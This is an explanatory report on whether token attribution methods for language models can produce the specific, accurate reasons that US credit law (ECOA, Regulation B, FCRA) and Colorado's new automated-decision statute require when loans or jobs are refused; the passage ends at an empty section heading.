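# Can token attribution satisfy legal duties to explain automated decisions made with language models?

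## How does a language model decide an application, and what is token attribution meant to explain?

Lenders and employers use software to help them decide whom to accept, and the law often requires them to tell rejected applicants why. A US creditor that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with its principal reasons. US employers have narrower duties, and European data protection law gives people rights to information about certain automated decisions. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make these duties harder to meet because nobody writes down the rules by which they reach an answer. A bank that lets one refuse a loan therefore cannot simply look up the reasons.

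Token attribution is one proposed way to recover the reasons for a language model's decision. Token attribution methods give each piece of the input text a number for its contribution to the decision. How useful those numbers could be to a lender depends on how the model produces its decision.

### From a loan file to a refusal

Here is an invented loan application, in the clipped style of a bank's records:

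> The applicant requests 12,000 dollars over 36 months to pay off card debt. Their income is 3,900 dollars a month. One card payment was 45 days late in October. Their job contract ends in March. They volunteer for a women's association.

Real applications usually start as rows in a table, and someone has to choose how to turn each row into text. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tried six formats on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. The same facts could appear as a list of fields and values, or as a sentence about a 32-year-old woman who wants a loan for education. The format affected both how well the models predicted repayment and how equally they treated men and women.

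The bank's software puts the text into a prompt and adds an instruction to answer "approve" or "deny". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines as the smallest units a model recognises: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation, where the numbers for later tokens pick up information from earlier ones. By the last position in the prompt, a single list of numbers, *h*, carries information from the whole file. From *h* the model calculates, for every token *t* in its vocabulary, the probability that *t* comes next:

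$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(w_t \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights that the model acquired for each token during training. Suppose that "deny" gets a probability of 0.66 and "approve" 0.33, with the last 0.01 spread over everything else in the vocabulary. The decision score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

$$S = \log\frac{P(\text{deny})}{P(\text{approve})} = (w_{\text{deny}} - w_{\text{approve}}) \cdot h$$

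The ratio is 2, so the score is about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that the two answers were equally likely, and the score rises as refusal becomes more likely relative to the other answer. The long sum in the first formula cancels out, so researchers can use the difference between two raw scores and ignore the rest of the vocabulary.

The bank still needs a rule that turns the score into a decision. The simplest rule sets the threshold at zero, so the bank refuses whenever "deny" is the more likely word. A more cautious bank could set the threshold at −0.5, and would then refuse anyone for whom "deny" has more than about 38 per cent of the two words' combined probability. The applicant with the October late payment is refused under either rule. An applicant with a score of −0.2 would get the loan from the first bank but not the second, with the same facts and the same model. An attribution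 breaks down the score, but doesn't explain why a bank chose its threshold.

The 0.66 is the probability of the model's next word, not the probability that the applicant will default. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, an online textbook chapter, warns that a lender would have to calibrate token probabilities against actual defaults before using them as estimates of risk.

Researchers read decisions out of models in much this way. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma 3 pairs of invented mortgage applications and blocked every reply except "A" for approval and "B" for denial. They measured the model's confidence as the raw score for approval minus the raw score for denial, so their sign is the opposite of the one used here. Blocking other replies is not always necessary. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry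 in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) used a medical task with the answers HIGH and LOW, and pooled the variants of each word, with and without capitals or a leading space. It found that the permitted answers together received at least 98 per cent of the probability in every run.

Many current models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. For one of these, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, *System1-Arena* (2026) reads the probabilities of the answer labels after the reasoning, so the score depends on the model's own text as well as on the input. A method that scores only the words of the loan file has to account for that reasoning somehow. Access to token probabilities can also be a problem. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they are easy to get for a user who does not go through a chatbot or a vendor's interface, but a bank that rents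 its model from a vendor may have less access to them.

### What an attribution looks like

A conventional credit scorecard hardly needs attribution. In logistic regression, a standard scorecard method, the log-odds of default are a constant plus the sum of each fact about the applicant multiplied by its coefficient. An analyst can read the contribution of a late payment directly from its term in that sum. A language model's last step has the same form, as *A Methodological Guide* explains, but it weights the entries of *h*, which have no labels, and no coefficient anywhere in the model belongs to "late payment". Attribution methods are meant to reconstruct a similar breakdown for a model that does not contain one.

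For the invented file, the result might look like this, once the analyst has added up the tokens in each passage:

| Passage | Contribution to the decision score |
|---|---|
| One card payment 45 days late in October | +0.8 |
| Job contract ends in March | +0.6 |
| Volunteers for a women's association | +0.2 |
| Income 3,900 dollars a month | −0.4 |
| Everything else | +0.1 |

Positive numbers push towards refusal. The contributions add up to 1.3, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.69 and the score of −0.61 for a reference input, here an imaginary file that the bank would approve. Many, but not all, methods make the contributions add up in this way. Some methods calculate the contributions from the slope of the decision score, while others delete or replace parts of the text and record how the score changes.

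Token attribution would appeal to a lender because it could supply the reasons for a refusal letter. The lender would rank the passages, take the top ones and put them into plain English, for example as a late card payment and a job contract that ends soon. Software could do this for every refusal, so no loan officer would have to reconstruct a decision that no person made. Banks also know the routine from older models. In 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that most said they could explain their AI systems in detail, in part by quantifying how much each input variable contributed, but that the banks had no common understanding of what "explainability" means.

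Text is less structured than a table of variables. Azime and colleagues ran token attributions on their loan files to find out which facts the models relied on, and called the results inconclusive. No feature stood out across models in the German and Ghanaian data. In the American data, the feature that stood out was Loan_ID, an arbitrary reference number such as LP002101. A lender that based its refusal letters on these attributions would have to tell applicants that it had refused them because of their file number. The attribution scores alone cannot show whether the models used the number or the method assigned it influence it did not have. If the models did use it, the stated reason would be true, but the lender should not be using the model.

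### Three uses of a language model

In the cases described so far, the model makes the decision itself. Lenders and employers also use language models for smaller tasks, and what there is to explain depends on the task.

**Deciding or scoring directly.** When a language model decides or scores an application directly, the decision score or a similar number produces the refusal, so an attribution at least tries to explain the right thing. There is little public evidence of this use in consumer lending. Ten of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops used AI for credit scoring, but none reported using generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that most relied on models built from decision trees, but they caution against generalising from so small a sample. In the United States, *Artificial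 Intelligence* (2025), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found generative AI in more limited use, generally to make employees more productive. It cited the Treasury's view that financial institutions confine such systems to work where they consider less explainability sufficient. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, also write that language models are not standard as stand-alone credit risk models.

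Accuracy is one reason for the caution. Azime and colleagues gave ten open models the loan files in their default format, and none predicted repayment as well as a plain logistic regression. A few did slightly better than the regression in other formats. The models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and FinMA families, which are old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

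The closest that lenders have publicly come to scoring applicants directly with a language model is to use the same architecture on financial records instead of text. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank launched a credit underwriting model of this kind, called nuFormer, in late 2025, according to American Banker's *Nubank reports 45% revenue increase in latest earnings*. By June 2026 the model was live in the bank's largest credit segment in Brazil, and Nubank was extending it to personal loans and to Mexico and Colombia (Nubank, 2026). Nubank converts a customer's history into a sequence of transactions, which are the model's tokens, much as a chatbot's software converts a sentence into words. Affirm, a US company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, began using a model of the same general type at American checkouts in 2026. It learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history,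 according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). Token attribution for such a model would assign importance to dated events, which may be easier to turn into reasons than fragments of prose. It is less clear whether business lenders use language models to score applicants. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that score borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules, but these tools need not be language models.

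Hiring offers a clearer case, because résumés are already prose. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the probability of hiring, on a ten-point scale, for 172,800 combinations of invented freelancers and projects. They chose that model partly because the freelance marketplace they studied already used it, which is evidence that some recruitment software includes a language model, but not that the model rejects people unaided. A weighted sum of the candidates' attributes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the ratings, which suggests that a few reasons might be enough to summarise such a model. However, the researchers had designed the attributes to vary independently, which they do not do in real résumés.

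A bank can use a language model to extract facts for a conventional scorecard. For example, the language model can find the contract's end date and pass "March" to an ordinary scoring model, which makes the decision. There is much better evidence for document work of this general kind. *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reports that TD, a Canadian-American bank, has an AI agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications. In Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans*, Gabe Nachand of the advisory firm Baker Tilly describes banks using AI mainly for routine work on loan files, such as matching terms across documents. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, lists legal and document analysis as one of the three main areas where banks are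 deploying generative AI.

In this arrangement, the scorecard provides the reasons for a refusal. Token attribution has a smaller role, in that it can help an auditor check which words led the model to record a date such as "March". If the model wrongly records the applicant as unemployed since March, the scorecard will produce a reason that describes the calculation correctly but is false about the applicant. Some lenders may not use named facts at all. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* describes a design in which a language model turns the applicant's free text into 384 or 768 unlabelled numbers, which go into a scoring model along with the usual variables. A scorecard-style explanation could then refer only to an input such as "number 212", and the bank would need something like token attribution to trace that number back to the applicant's words.

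**Drafting the letter.** The bank decides by other means, ranks its reasons, and has a language model put them into readable prose. The same chapter calls the model in this role "a rendering engine, not a decision engine". Attribution applied to this model would explain why the letter contains the words "late payment", but not why the bank refused. It is hard to establish how many lenders work this way. The Credit Union Connection reported on a survey of 106 US lenders in August 2025, in which 67 per cent had carried out a generative AI strategy or would do so by 2026. The software vendor Zest AI commissioned the survey, and a generative AI strategy may not involve drafting letters. There is even less public evidence on employers' use of language models for extraction and letter drafting.

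Token attribution therefore matters most when a language model decides applications directly, which is the use with the least public documentation in lending, and when a scorecard uses unlabelled numbers from a language model.

### Discrimination, and the question to answer

Lenders and employers must also avoid unlawful discrimination, and an attribution may be relevant to that duty too. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids or restricts as a basis for decisions. A proxy is information that is not itself protected but stands in for a protected attribute, as a first name or neighbourhood can. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice. Credit lawyers call the test for disparate impact the "effects test".

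The invented file doesn't mention the applicant's sex, but the volunteer work is a fairly good proxy for it. If the word "women's" raises the decision score, the bank may be treating the applicant worse for being a woman, and the +0.2 in the table would be a clue. The job contract raises a different problem. A rule against lending to people whose contracts end soon is neutral on its face, but it could have a disparate impact if more women than men in the bank's market hold such contracts.

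The question is whether numbers like those in the table can support a statement of reasons that is accurate, specific and complete. For this applicant, an accurate statement would name the late payment only if it moved the model towards refusal. A specific statement would mention that the contract ends in March, because "employment" alone would leave the applicant guessing. A complete statement would include every main factor, even one the bank would prefer not to disclose, such as the women's association.

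## What must a US lender tell a person it refuses?

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The original 1974 act barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and the amendments added other grounds, such as race and age. According to the Senate report on the amendments, which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit quoted in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the duty to explain was meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake.

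The Act, in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, gives anyone who suffers "adverse action" a right to a statement of reasons, which is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". Adverse action means refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, or refusing to lend on substantially the terms requested. The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and an official interpretation, which consists of numbered comments on each section. A lender that follows these comments in good faith gains protection under the Act, as the CFPB (2014) noted in an earlier edition.

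### The notice and its deadlines

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and include either the reasons or a notice that the applicant can ask for them. An applicant who gets only the notice has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A lender may therefore have to explain a refusal about four months after it received the application. By then, a bank that rents its language model from a vendor may have lost access to the version that made the decision. The bank would have to calculate any attribution when it makes the decision, or keep both the model and the exact prompt.

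A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give both the notice of refusal and the reasons orally.

The lender must give specific reasons, including the "principal reason(s)" for the decision. It cannot meet this standard by citing its internal policies or by telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score. The bank in the invented example would have to name whatever in the file raised the applicant's decision score. Reporting that the score was 0.69 and the cut-off was zero would not be enough.

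### Which facts count as reasons

The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, is more exact, requiring in comment 9(b)(2)-2 that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender using a scorecard with ten variables can cite only those ten. The requirement rules out much less for a language model, which processes every word in the file. In a loose sense, the model in the example considered the loan's length and the volunteer work as well as the late payment. Which factors the lender must disclose therefore depends mostly on the meaning of "principal", which Regulation B does not define.

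Comment 1 sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Comment 4, on credit scoring systems, requires lenders to disclose every factor that was a principal reason. A lender can easily follow both comments when a few facts dominate. If a dozen passages had each raised the score by about the same amount, a list of four would omit eight that mattered about as much, and a list of twelve would be hard for the applicant to use. The lender would have to decide which reasons were principal, and the comments set no threshold.

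Comment 4 also requires the lender to disclose a factor even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, such as the age of a car. This matters for language models, which can respond to facts that no loan officer would think of. If volunteering for a women's association was a principal reason for the refusal, the bank would have to say so in the letter even though the letter would then be evidence of sex discrimination, which is how the Senate report expected the duty to work.

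Under comment 3, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank could probably write "remaining term of employment contract" without mentioning March. The letter therefore needs only to name the factors, but the sizes of their contributions matter because the bank needs some basis for choosing which ones to include.

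A lender must describe its reasons accurately. The CFPB supplies sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but under its comments on those forms, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest item if that was not the factor it used. For example, a lender that checks only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Software that maps tokens onto a standard list of reasons could easily make this mistake, as could a language model that drafts the letter and replaces an unusual reason with a more familiar one.

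### Two accepted ways to choose the reasons

Comment 5 does not prescribe a method for choosing reasons under a credit scoring system, but gives two that are acceptable. Both start from the points that the applicant scored on each factor and compare them with an average:

$$\text{shortfall}_k = \bar{s}_k - s_k$$

Here *s* is the applicant's score on factor *k* and *s̄* is the average score on the same factor. The lender reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. It can take the average over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or over all applicants. Suppose a bank's scorecard has a pass mark of 65 and gives the following points:

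| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those who just passed | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| Job security | 8 | 24 | 26 | 16 | 18 |
| Income | 20 | 21 | 27 | 1 | 7 |

This applicant's biggest problem is job security if the bank compares them with the average for applicants who just passed, but payment history if it uses the average for all applicants. Comment 5 accepts both averages. A bank that gave both reasons would send much the same letter whichever average it used, but if it gave only one, the reason would depend on the average it had chosen.

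A lender may use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to one of these two. A bank with a scorecard can check a new method by running it alongside an accepted one and comparing the lists of reasons. A language model doesn't assign points for payment history or job security, so the bank has nothing to put into the accepted formula. Token attribution could supply numbers to use in place of the points, although how to rank reasons with them is a separate problem. But the bank could not check those numbers against the accepted methods, because it would have no independent scores to run those methods on.

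### The credit score has its own list of reasons

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers information that a lender gets from outside, such as a credit bureau's report. The two laws serve different purposes, and a lender often has to comply with both, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must tell the applicant which company supplied it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries about the applicant is one of them. The FCRA definition quoted in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says key factors are all the relevant reasons that lowered this person's score, listed in order of importance, whereas the ECOA comments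 do not require any order.

The key factors explain the credit score, which may be only one part of the lender's decision. Suppose a bank buys a score and puts it in the prompt with the rest of the applicant's file. The score is mediocre because of high card balances, but the model refuses the application mainly because the applicant's job contract ends in March. The bank then has to disclose the card balances as a key factor and the contract as a principal reason. Under Comment 9, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to disclose the principal reasons.

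The FCRA duty can apply even when a report contains nothing bad. In *Fischl*, the lender had refused credit partly because the report showed too little history, and the Fifth Circuit held that it should have disclosed its use of the report. A lender that pastes a whole credit report into a prompt would struggle to show that the report did not affect the model's answer, so it is safer to disclose the source every time.

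### Is a language model a scoring system?

Regulation B distinguishes credit scoring systems from judgmental ones, and its drafters plainly had scorecards and loan officers in mind. The CFPB's definitions describe a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes" of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To get the full legal benefits of that label, a system must also be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which involves four conditions:

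- its data come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period;
- its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness;
- they developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods;
- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when necessary.

A system that fails these conditions is legally "judgmental", even if no person exercises judgment. A general-purpose language model that a bank prompts to approve or deny applications would probably fail at least the first two, since its developers trained it on a broad mass of text and not specifically for lending. A model trained further on the bank's own loan outcomes is more likely to qualify, provided that the bank validates it and revalidates it when the vendor changes the underlying model. Models trained on financial records from the start, like those at Nubank and Affirm,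 seem to fit the definition better still.

The label has the clearest consequences for age. A qualifying scoring system may use age as a predictive factor, as long as age does not count against applicants who are 62 or older. A judgmental system may consider age only to determine a "pertinent element of creditworthiness", meaning information with a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. A loan officer can follow that rule, but it is much harder to confine a language model to one permitted use of a fact in its prompt. Some of the loan files that Azime and colleagues turned into sentences mentioned the applicant's age.

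A lender must give accurate principal reasons for a refusal whether its model counts as a scoring system or a judgmental one, because the general requirements in the rule and in comment 2 apply to both. A prompted language model could be a scoring system in the broad, mechanical sense and still count as judgmental because it lacks statistical validation, so it is unclear whether comments 4 and 5 or comment 6 would apply to it. Comment 6 requires a lender with a judgmental system to give factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", which, read literally, leaves a gap when no person made the decision. But a bank could not escape its duty by arguing that its model belongs to neither category, because the official interpretation, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, applies the Act and the regulation to "all methods of credit evaluation". The bank might lose the reassurance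 of comment 5's accepted methods, which are for scoring systems.

Comment 7 covers decisions that combine a scorecard with a judgmental review, and banks are likely to need it. If an applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If the applicant passes the scorecard but fails the review, the reasons must come from the review, even if both stages looked at the same facts. If the score falls in a grey area and the review decides the outcome, the reasons must come from both. A bank that uses a scorecard first and a language model for borderline files would therefore have to explain the language model's part as well, even though the scorecard's reasons are easier to produce.

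### Refusal letters in court

The facts of *Fischl* are a useful test of what "specific" means. In September 1980, Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 in credit to buy a BMW. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) refused him because his credit history was short and he had never kept up monthly payments as large as the car would require. GMAC told him by letter only that "credit references are insufficient". The trial court found this explanation adequate, partly because it resembled an item on the official checklist.

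The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. It called the stated reason "misleading, or at best excessively vague", since the phrase suggested that something was wrong with Fischl's references when the real problem was how little they showed. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct an error or detect discrimination. GMAC staff gave him better reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that this did not make up for the letter's defects. The phrase's resemblance to the checklist did not protect GMAC either. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider damages, which it noted could cover humiliation and injury to credit reputation as well as financial loss.

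This decision is in some tension with comment 3, which lets a lender name a factor without saying what was wrong with it. The two are compatible if the factor is narrow enough. "Credit references" covered too many possibilities for any applicant to know what to fix, whereas "length of credit history" would have told Fischl what to work on, even without the words "too short".

*Fischl* built on a 1979 consent judgment, obtained by the Justice Department, that barred the retailer Montgomery Ward from giving "insufficient credit references" as a reason without saying how they were insufficient. Because the parties agreed to that judgment, it is weaker authority than a contested ruling. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) recounts that the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on *Fischl* in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004) for the point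 that a duty to explain discourages discrimination.

None of these decisions depended on a machine-learning model, and *Fischl* would have been harder to decide if one had been involved. GMAC's credit supervisor knew why he had refused the loan, and the court could compare his reasons with the letter. If a language model had made the decision, both sides would have needed other evidence of the real reasons before anyone could call the letter misleading. The lender or the applicant might offer token attributions as that evidence.

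### What the CFPB withdrew, and what still applies

From 2022 to 2025, CFPB guidance addressed almost exactly this problem. Under Circular 2022-03, lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own technology was no defence. An endnote on methods like token attribution described after-the-fact explanations as approximations of a model. It warned that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which might be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

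Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to use sample reasons from the checklist that were inaccurate or too broad. In one of its examples, an algorithm refused someone because of their profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably be an inadequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted income. In another, a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that used a job title or shop name from a bank statement.

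The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents withdrawn at once, as the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) reports. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three general grounds: the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had relied on the guidance in a way that justified keeping it. The notice contains no specific criticism of either circular and describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

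The law on notices did not change, because the circulars had never been binding on lenders and mostly restated the Act, section 1002.9 and the official interpretation, all of which remain in force. In 1983, long before the circulars, the Fifth Circuit quoted a version of the rule against ticking the closest reason. The real losses are the circulars' worked examples and the endnote on validating explanations, which have no equivalent in the official comments. With no published CFPB view against it, a lender can now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough, but it would still have to explain how a reason that omits the applicant's profession "accurately describes" the factor its model used.

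The CFPB made two more sets of changes in 2026, and its summary of them in *12 CFR Part 1002* mentions no changes to the notice rules. In April it removed the effects test from Regulation B. In May it dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to the government about small-business loans, which does not change what they must tell applicants.

The CFPB's withdrawal of its guidance does affect enforcement. In the withdrawal notice, the bureau promised to give low priority to action against firms that do not follow the withdrawn guidance, and to limit its enforcement to what statutes require. It also pointed out that other regulators and state attorneys general have overlapping powers. Applicants can also sue, as Fischl did, so a bank that gives inaccurate reasons still faces legal risk.

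Other regulators also addressed AI in lending during 2026, but their positions differed. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, argued that banks should decide how best to use new technology, according to Campbell's *Fed's Bowman* (2026). In September, state banking regulators set out how their examiners may assess AI, including generative AI, which remains outside federal guidance on model risk, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, the Federal Reserve was more cautious. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported its warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in underwriting. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was also giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

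Speeches and examination guides affect what a bank must be ready to show, although they cannot amend Regulation B. The warning about employment records applies directly to the applicant whose contract ends in March. If the contract was a principal reason for the refusal, the bank must say so, which gives the applicant a starting point for asking whether the contract was a proxy for something else.

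### Six tests for a statement of reasons

The Act, the rule and the comments do not require a particular technology, so a lender may use token attribution if the reasons it produces are good enough. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret the legal requirement of accuracy as one of faithfulness, arguing from both the regulation's text and the Act's purposes that the reasons must reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. They also show that standard measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations is better, so a lender cannot prove that an explanation is faithful by quoting a single favourable score.

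A lender that wants to take its reasons from token attributions would have to show that they are:

1. Accurate: the model used the stated facts when it decided this application. A plausible reason that would fit most refused applicants is not enough.
2. Principal: the stated facts did more to produce the refusal than the facts that the lender left out.
3. Complete: no principal reason is missing, including one that is embarrassing or suggests discrimination.
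4. Specific: the wording picks out the fact that counted, as "insufficient bank references" does and "insufficient credit references" may not.
5. Understandable: an ordinary applicant can recognise the fact, check it and, where possible, do something about it. This test rests more on the purposes that the court applied in *Fischl* than on the wording of the rule.
6. Ready in time: the lender can produce the reasons within 30 days of the completed application, or within 30 days of a later request, from the model and file that it used for the original decision.

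## What must a US employer tell a person it rejects?

A US employer can usually reject a job applicant without giving a reason, even if a language model screened out the résumé. ECOA entitles rejected loan applicants to a statement of reasons, but no general federal law gives job applicants the same right. Federal law forbids employers to reject people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, but an employer normally has to defend its reasons only after someone files a charge or a lawsuit.

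### Background checks and scores from vendors

Federal law requires more of an employer that buys information about applicants. The FCRA covers hiring as well as lending. It applies when an employer obtains a consumer report, such as a background check, from a company that assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply it to others.

The employer must tell the applicant about the report in a separate document and get their written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting the applicant even partly because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. After the rejection, it must tell them which company supplied the report, how to get a free copy and how to dispute errors. It must also say that the company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The Act does not require the employer to give reasons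 either. An applicant may therefore discover that a background check lists someone else's conviction but never learn whether the employer rejected them because of it.

An employer that runs its own language model on the résumés it receives has no consumer report to disclose. A score bought from an outside vendor may be a consumer report. In Circular 2024-06, issued in October 2024, the CFPB said the FCRA can cover algorithmic scores that employers buy to assess applicants and workers. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with its guidance on credit notices. The Act's definitions did not change, so applicants can still argue in court that a vendor's score is a consumer report.

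Two applicants made that argument in a California state court in January 2026, when they sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. They alleged that Eightfold combines applications with data from elsewhere and rates each candidate's likelihood of success from zero to five, without letting candidates see or dispute the result. Eightfold denied scraping social media and said it relied on data from candidates and its customers. The source of the data matters because a vendor that only processes an employer's own files looks less like a company that assembles information about people for others. Even if the applicants' theory succeeds, candidates will get a copy of the report and a chance to correct it, but no statement of reasons.

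### Colorado's statute

Colorado has come closer to giving job applicants a right to reasons. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, covers employment and lending, among other fields. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 (Byte Back law blog, 2026).

The statute regulates automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking candidates. A language model that scores résumés would usually qualify. A tool used solely to summarise or draft material for human review would not, and the statute also exempts the routine communication of decisions. A model that only drafts the rejection letter is therefore probably outside the law.

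An employer must give notice that it uses a covered system, and can do so with a prominent public posting. If the system materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The employer must also explain how to find out more about the system and its data, correct false personal data and ask for a human review.

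A description of the system's role need not include the reason for a rejection. Suppose a language model scores résumés from 0 to 100, a recruiter rejects everyone below 60, and a candidate gets 41. The employer could describe that procedure accurately without revealing why the candidate got 41. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the new statute replaced before the 2024 law took effect, would have expressly required disclosure of the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists detailed consumer disclosures among the provisions the legislature dropped.

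The new statute does require something like reasons at a later stage. A rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". For the candidate with 41 points, the reviewer would need to know what in the résumé lowered the score.

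Token attribution could supply those factors if it is accurate enough. The statute does not entitle the reviewer to source code, model weights or other trade secrets. This may be a problem for attribution methods that need the weights, but the vendor could run the calculation and hand over only the results. The vendor must also give employers instructions for human review where applicable. The vendor and the employer must each keep, for at least three years, the records they need to show compliance. The statute lists version identifiers as an example.

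### What the draft rules added

The statute directed the attorney general to write rules on what a rejected person must be told. The first formal draft, filed on 11 August 2026, brought back the requirement to give principal reasons. Rule 6.4 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required employers to describe the principal reasons for an adverse outcome accurately and specifically. Citing an applicant's "credit score and length of employment" would have been enough, but not citing internal standards alone. That is roughly the level of detail that Regulation B requires of lenders.

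The draft would have gone further than federal credit law in some respects. If a score was one of the principal reasons, the employer would have had to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. If the system had drawn an inference about the applicant, the employer would have had to identify the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects someone because of their socioeconomic status, inferred from their employment history and location.

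An employer would find it hard to meet the rule on inferences with token attribution alone. Suppose the attribution traces most of the candidate's shortfall to a home address and the words describing a two-year gap between jobs. This identifies the data but not what the model inferred from it. The model might have treated the gap as a sign of outdated skills, poor health or time spent raising children, and an applicant would answer each of these differently. An employer that picked the most plausible inference would be guessing at the reason for its decision.

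Under the draft, an employer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have failed to comply. The CFPB had taken the same position on credit in the guidance it withdrew. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers cannot use a vendor's tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor cannot produce the principal reasons for an individual output. The draft also said that vendors should tell employers, as appropriate, how to determine the "primary factors" behind an output. A vendor could have offered token attribution for this purpose, but the employer would still have been responsible for its accuracy.

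Whether the attorney general could issue a rule requiring reasons is debatable. The legislature replaced a law that mentioned principal reasons with one that mentions only the system's role, which suggests that it wanted less disclosure. But it also told the attorney general to clarify the disclosures and declared that consumers should receive "meaningful and understandable information", which a letter describing only the procedure hardly gives a rejected candidate.

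### What is known of the adopted rules

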